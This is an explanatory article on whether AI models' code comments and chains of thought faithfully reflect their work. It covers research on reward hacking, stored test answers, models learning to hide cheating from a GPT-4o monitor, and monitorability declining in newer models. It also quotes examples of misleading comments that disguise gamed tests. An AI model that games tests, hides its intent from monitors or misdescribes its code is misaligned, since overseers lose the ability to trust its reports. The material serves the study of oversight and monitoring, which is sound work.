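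Layout is part of the surface form of code, and a model may keep its lines within a project's length limit in the same way, without a count that it could report at the time. If a user later asks about the line length, the question may prompt the model to put the number into a form it can report. The answer could then be accurate even though the model didn't use the number in that form when it wrote the code.

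A similar experiment used passages in Spanish. When the researchers replaced the reportable content for "Spanish" with that for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the same language as the passage, named a French one. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model might likewise follow a codebase's naming style without relying on anything it could report about that style, although none of these experiments involved writing code.

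Some intermediate results are easier to report than the steps that produce them. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. The model could therefore have mentioned 21 on the way to the answer, but the lens didn't show how the network added 4 and 17. This would fit the mismatch in Haiku's explanation if a model can often report the results of its computation but must fall back on describing a familiar method when asked how it got them.

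In one example, the lens also showed that a model had noticed a bug in code that the researchers gave it to read. In another model, which researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens picked up the words "secretly" and "trick". A model can therefore leave out of its output something it could have put into words, so an omission from a comment doesn't show that the model was unable to mention it.

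The Jacobian lens only approximates what the model can report. It covers only concepts that match a single token, and many important programming ideas take several words. In one test, the researchers swapped concepts such as countries, months and numbers across 16 kinds of question. The model's most likely answer changed to the expected one in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of numbers worked especially poorly, so the absence of a number from the lens doesn't prove that the model had no reportable count. In the experiment with line breaks, though, numbers did appear in the lens when the researchers asked for them, so a failure of the lens is less likely there.

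Researchers could use the lens to study contradictions within a single piece of code. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 kept the planted name `attraction` beside a comment that correctly described repulsion. Researchers could check whether "repulsion" was already available when the model copied the wrong name or only when it began the comment.

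## How does training change what a model writes about its own work?

The comments a model writes, and how far they match its internal signals, depend partly on what its developers rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model that can already write text and code attempts many tasks, and software scores each attempt and adjusts the network's weights to make the text of high-scoring attempts more probable. In a simple version, the adjustment is proportional to

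(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(text | prompt)

where *R* is the attempt's score, *b* is the average score, and the last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more probable.

Training adjusts the probability of all the text in an attempt, even if the score depends on only part of it. When the score comes entirely from tests, comments can't affect it directly, because Python discards them. Training still makes a comment more probable whenever the program around it passes. Over many attempts, it favours comments that help the model write working code, since those appear in passing programs more often, but it also reinforces some that didn't help.

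Training shapes comments more strongly if a person or another model also scores how the code reads. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 0.5 if the model discloses in a comment that the program stores the test answers. Suppose also that the model's genuine attempts pass only 20% of the time.

| What the model writes | Average score |
|---|---|
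| A genuine attempt | 0.2 |
| Stored answers and a comment admitting it | 0.5 |
| Stored answers and a conventional comment | 1.0 |

Doubling the penalty lowers the second score to 0, but the third stays at 1.0. Training would therefore remove the admission and keep the stored answers, since the model would not score higher by computing them differently. The penalty would discourage special-casing only if it were hard for the model to special-case without writing the admission.

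Developers can choose not to score the chain of thought. Code comments are harder to leave unscored because they are part of the output, which developers have to train to be useful and acceptable to users.

### Penalising a stated intent to cheat

The best-known experiment on this kind of pressure concerns chains of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) studied an advanced OpenAI reasoning model as it learned to write code by reinforcement learning. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed, and during training it discovered two ways to avoid running the tests properly. The researchers had GPT-4o look for cheating in two versions of the record. One contained only the model's actions and final output, including any code comments, while the other also contained its chain of thought.

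Given only the model's actions and output, GPT-4o caught 60% of the cases in which the model used either trick. Given the chain of thought as well, it caught 95%. About 81% of its flags were correct without the chain of thought and 77% with it, but these figures are too low because they count a flag as wrong if it concerned another kind of cheating. In AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, adding the reasoning increased the number of missed cases. The earlier model's chain of thought often included explicit plans to cheat. In one case, it included the reasoning that a real solution would be hard and that the model could "fudge" the function that the tests checked.

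In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The model was able to edit the tests, but they told it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one when they restored the original tests. When they rewarded the model only for passing, it cheated more often as training went on. By halfway through training, GPT-4o could catch nearly all of this cheating by reading only the model's chain of thought.

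The researchers then trained the model again under a stricter rule that rewarded it only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o found no sign of cheating in the model's reasoning. The model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than before. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o now caught almost none of the cheating.

The penalty removed most of the value of a clean chain of thought as evidence. Suppose GPT-4o catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts (the second figure is invented). A chain of thought it doesn't flag then lowers the probability that the model cheated from 50% to about 5% (a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.90). If GPT-4o catches 2% of cheating after the penalty and wrongly flags nothing, the ratio is 0.98 and the probability falls only to about 49%.

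Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the reward unchanged and using GPT-4o only to reject suspicious solutions afterwards, with up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the penalised model was better because it solved more tasks and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of cheating solutions that GPT-4o accepted began to rise quickly for the penalised model but stayed low for the unpenalised one. By the middle of training, however, the unpenalised model often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

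OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes an example from each model that shows text it wrote in the code. The unpenalised model wrote in its chain of thought that it would skip all the tests, but in the code it blamed an unfinished component. In its chain of thought, the penalised model discussed possible causes of a bug. It then removed a test's only check. In a comment, it wrote that the value might be 0 or 1 depending on the implementation, and described the change as "Adjusting expectation".

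In both examples, the text inside the code contained a technical excuse, even though only one model had learned to keep its intent out of its chain of thought. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens. The penalty applied only to the chain of thought, and the experiment did not measure its effect on comments. Any claim that a similar penalty would make comments less honest is an inference from how training works, although a fairly safe one if graders read the comments and mark down admissions.

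The cheating was simple, and it was easier to hide because GPT-4o couldn't see the model's actions. METR's experiments with hard hints suggest that more complicated cheating might require written reasoning, though Baker and colleagues expect models to need less written reasoning as they improve.

In 2025, OpenAI advised against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. If users need to see an acceptable version, it recommended having a separate model summarise it. A developer could also have a separate model write the code's comments. Those comments might describe the program well, but they would be the second model's interpretation of the code.

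### Pressure that nobody intended

Developers can accidentally influence what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and investigated the effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused about deploying those models. It tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to leave power-seeking goals or other worrying thoughts out of their chains of thought.

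Baker and colleagues list subtler ways that training can change what a model writes about its work. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the final output, so a model that learns to write acceptable output may start to write its reasoning in the same way. A penalty for long reasoning, which developers might add to save money, could lead a model to do more of its work without writing it down. Even fixing the loopholes that a monitor finds creates slight pressure toward the ones it misses, because training can still reward them.

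A model can also disclose less about how it reached an answer when training rewards only the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* trained a small Qwen model on maths problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints in the prompt. As ordinary reinforcement learning continued, the model's reasoning less and less often acknowledged the hints it followed, although training had not penalised it for mentioning them. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models often wrote false justifications for their choices instead of saying they had used the hints.

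These results also concern reasoning text. They suggest that developers can't assume code comments will stay informative, even if they never score the comments' wording, but none of these experiments measured what the comments disclosed.

### Clean code with suspicious reasoning

If grading text for its appearance is risky, a developer might ignore the text and reward the model when its program solves the general problem. An informal experiment on GPT-4o-mini suggests that this can reinforce bad reasons along with good code.

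The researchers used coding problems whose prompts included some tests, one of which was wrong, so the model had to special-case to pass them all. They first generated solutions with an extra instruction that encouraged special-casing, and the model special-cased 28% of the time. They kept only solutions that didn't special-case, using another model's judgement and their own checks, which left 146. Then they removed the extra instruction from the prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions and their reasoning.

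None of the programs in the training data used special-casing, yet after training the model special-cased more often on new problems of the same kind. Special-casing fell when the researchers kept the instruction in the prompt during training.

The reasoning traces that came with the programs probably explain this. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one problem, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the incorrect test, but it returned `min(x, y, z)`, which is correct and gives a reviewer no sign of the alternative.

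Training without the encouraging instruction taught the model to reason about satisfying tests even when nobody had asked it to, and it sometimes acted on that reasoning on new problems. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o special-cased more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, special-cased less. In every model, removing the instruction still led to more special-casing than keeping it, so the effect didn't depend entirely on the hidden traces involved in subliminal learning, which only a closely related model can pick up.

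The researchers did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, so they could not tell whether the clean code alone caused any of the effect. Without that test, the visible reasoning is the simplest explanation. The sample was also small, and the model learned by imitating selected solutions rather than through reinforcement learning with a score for each attempt. The researchers are almost certain that their procedure is not why the most advanced models cheat today.

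Even so, two models could write identical clean functions during training, one of them after considering whether to cheat, and behave differently later. A grader who sees only the functions would give both the same score.

### Training the reasoning to show the shortcut

Several groups have tried to train models whose reasoning matches their output more closely. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets three requirements for a prompt *P*, a chain of thought *C* and an answer *A*:

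- *H*(*A* | *C*) should be low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain.
- *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) should be close to zero. This is how much more the prompt reveals about the answer once the chain is known.
- Changing *C* should change *A*.

Suppose a model's reasoning discusses dynamic programming, but its program hard-codes the answers to three tests from the prompt. The second requirement is not met, because someone who has read the reasoning could still predict the program much better by also looking at the tests.

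The researchers kept the tasks and rewards the same but changed how the model learned from each attempt. In one version, CoT Gradient, only the network's computation at the chain of thought contributes directly to the weight update. In another, the update mask, the answer can't draw directly on the prompt during the update calculation, so useful information has to pass through the reasoning.

In one experiment, Gemma3-4B, a small model, had to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed some tests, and the model was rewarded for passing them. With both ordinary training and the new methods, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, often because it had written a lookup table of the visible tests' answers.

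After ordinary training, the model almost never revealed the table in its reasoning. It revealed the table much more often when trained with CoT Gradient, the update mask or one other method, and CoT Gradient was the most consistent. A fourth method, which blocked only the learning signal between answer and prompt, did no better than ordinary training. A table counted as revealed if code for it also appeared in the reasoning, and using a language model as the judge gave a similar pattern. The results were much the same for a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

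In the published example, the ordinary model listed unhandled cases in its reasoning, such as an empty list, and suggested a sensible way to compare two grids, but then submitted a lookup table. Models trained with the three successful methods included the table in their reasoning but still introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program. A monitor could spot the shortcut in the code, even though the prose misdescribed it.

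The methods made the cheating easier to audit, according to the researchers, but didn't stop it. They improved only the chain of thought, and code comments are part of the answer. A model trained this way could therefore work out a lookup table in its reasoning and still label it "dynamic programming" in a comment.

Other methods change the reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward reasoning that is informative about the output. One standard measure of this is

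*I*(*C*; *A* | *P*) = *H*(*A* | *P*) − *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*)

or how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes the target in more practical terms, as the accuracy of a monitor that reads the reasoning.

Rewarding an accurate monitor is very different from penalising a model when a monitor flags it. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point. Under Baker and colleagues' rule, a flag cancels the point. Under an invented alternative, the model gets an extra half point whenever the monitor's verdict is correct:

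| Passing attempt | Score if a flag cancels the reward | Score if an accurate verdict earns a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution, no flag | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cheats and says so, flagged | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cheats and hides it, no flag | 1 | 1 |

The penalty treats hidden cheating the same as honest work. The bonus makes hiding the worst choice but doesn't discourage open cheating, which would need a separate remedy. To apply the bonus, someone must also know which attempts were cheating. Baker and colleagues could check this by restoring the original tests, but they warn that developers may have no such check for complicated tasks.

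A model might also learn what a particular monitor responds to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) therefore sets three aims for training. Training should not make a model better at manipulating its reasoning, for example by teaching it to write reasoning that looks easy to monitor while it can still conceal things selectively. It should also improve the least monitorable cases and preserve the model's useful abilities. The paper's training objective encodes the last two aims. No objective can guarantee the first, but leaving the monitor's verdicts out of training at least avoids giving the model a specific monitor to evade. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes a different precaution in its reinforcement-learning experiments, using one model to judge the reasoning during training and three others as monitors in the evaluation.

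Another approach trains for agreement between a model's account and its behaviour. In counterfactual simulation training, by Hase and Potts (2026), a second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first will do when the prompt changes. The first model earns more when its reasoning helps with the prediction. If *x* is the original prompt, *x*′ the changed one and *a*′ the model's actual answer to *x*′, the reward might be

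*s*(*a*′ | *x*, *C*, *x*′)

which is the probability that the second model gives to *a*′ after reading the reasoning *C*. This resembles the test that Mayne and colleagues used to measure explanations.

A developer could apply the same idea to comments. If a comment says that a function handles every set of coins, a second model could use it to predict what the first will write when the tests change. If the first model stores the test answers, it would write a different table for the new tests, so the prediction would be wrong and the comment would receive little reward. This extension is speculative, and it could reward comments that help predict the model but don't help the person who maintains the code.

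### Models that need less written reasoning

OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring to get harder. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two indirect signs of how easy a model is to monitor. These are how well it performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought when instructed to.

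Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text did better without written reasoning, as did models with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase models' control over their reasoning, which complicates the finding in OpenAI's March 2026 controllability study that reinforcement learning reduced it. Pachocki and colleagues call the measures of both abilities imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

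According to Inc. Russia, the study compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests those with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. Inc. Russia also reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a developer may have to pay more for a model that is easier to monitor.

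OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. When Astra misbehaved, its written reasoning often lacked the evidence a monitor needed, according to the system card as quoted by The Stack. OpenAI linked the change to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI said that neither changes to the network's design nor direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI overlooked the training text, which may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. The November study gives some support to looking at training data, but it examined text written by models, not text about monitoring. It also found that some design changes help models reason without a chain of thought. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's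 claim, because design changes can matter in general without explaining Astra's results.

In its September 2026 statement, OpenAI stressed that evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which it was instructed to try. OpenAI had not seen Astra conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote out less of its reasoning rather than because it behaved better.

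These measurements all concern the chain of thought, so extending them to code comments is an inference. But a model that needs to write out less of its reasoning also has less need to reason in comments, so the comments it still writes are more likely to reflect convention, instructions and graders' preferences.
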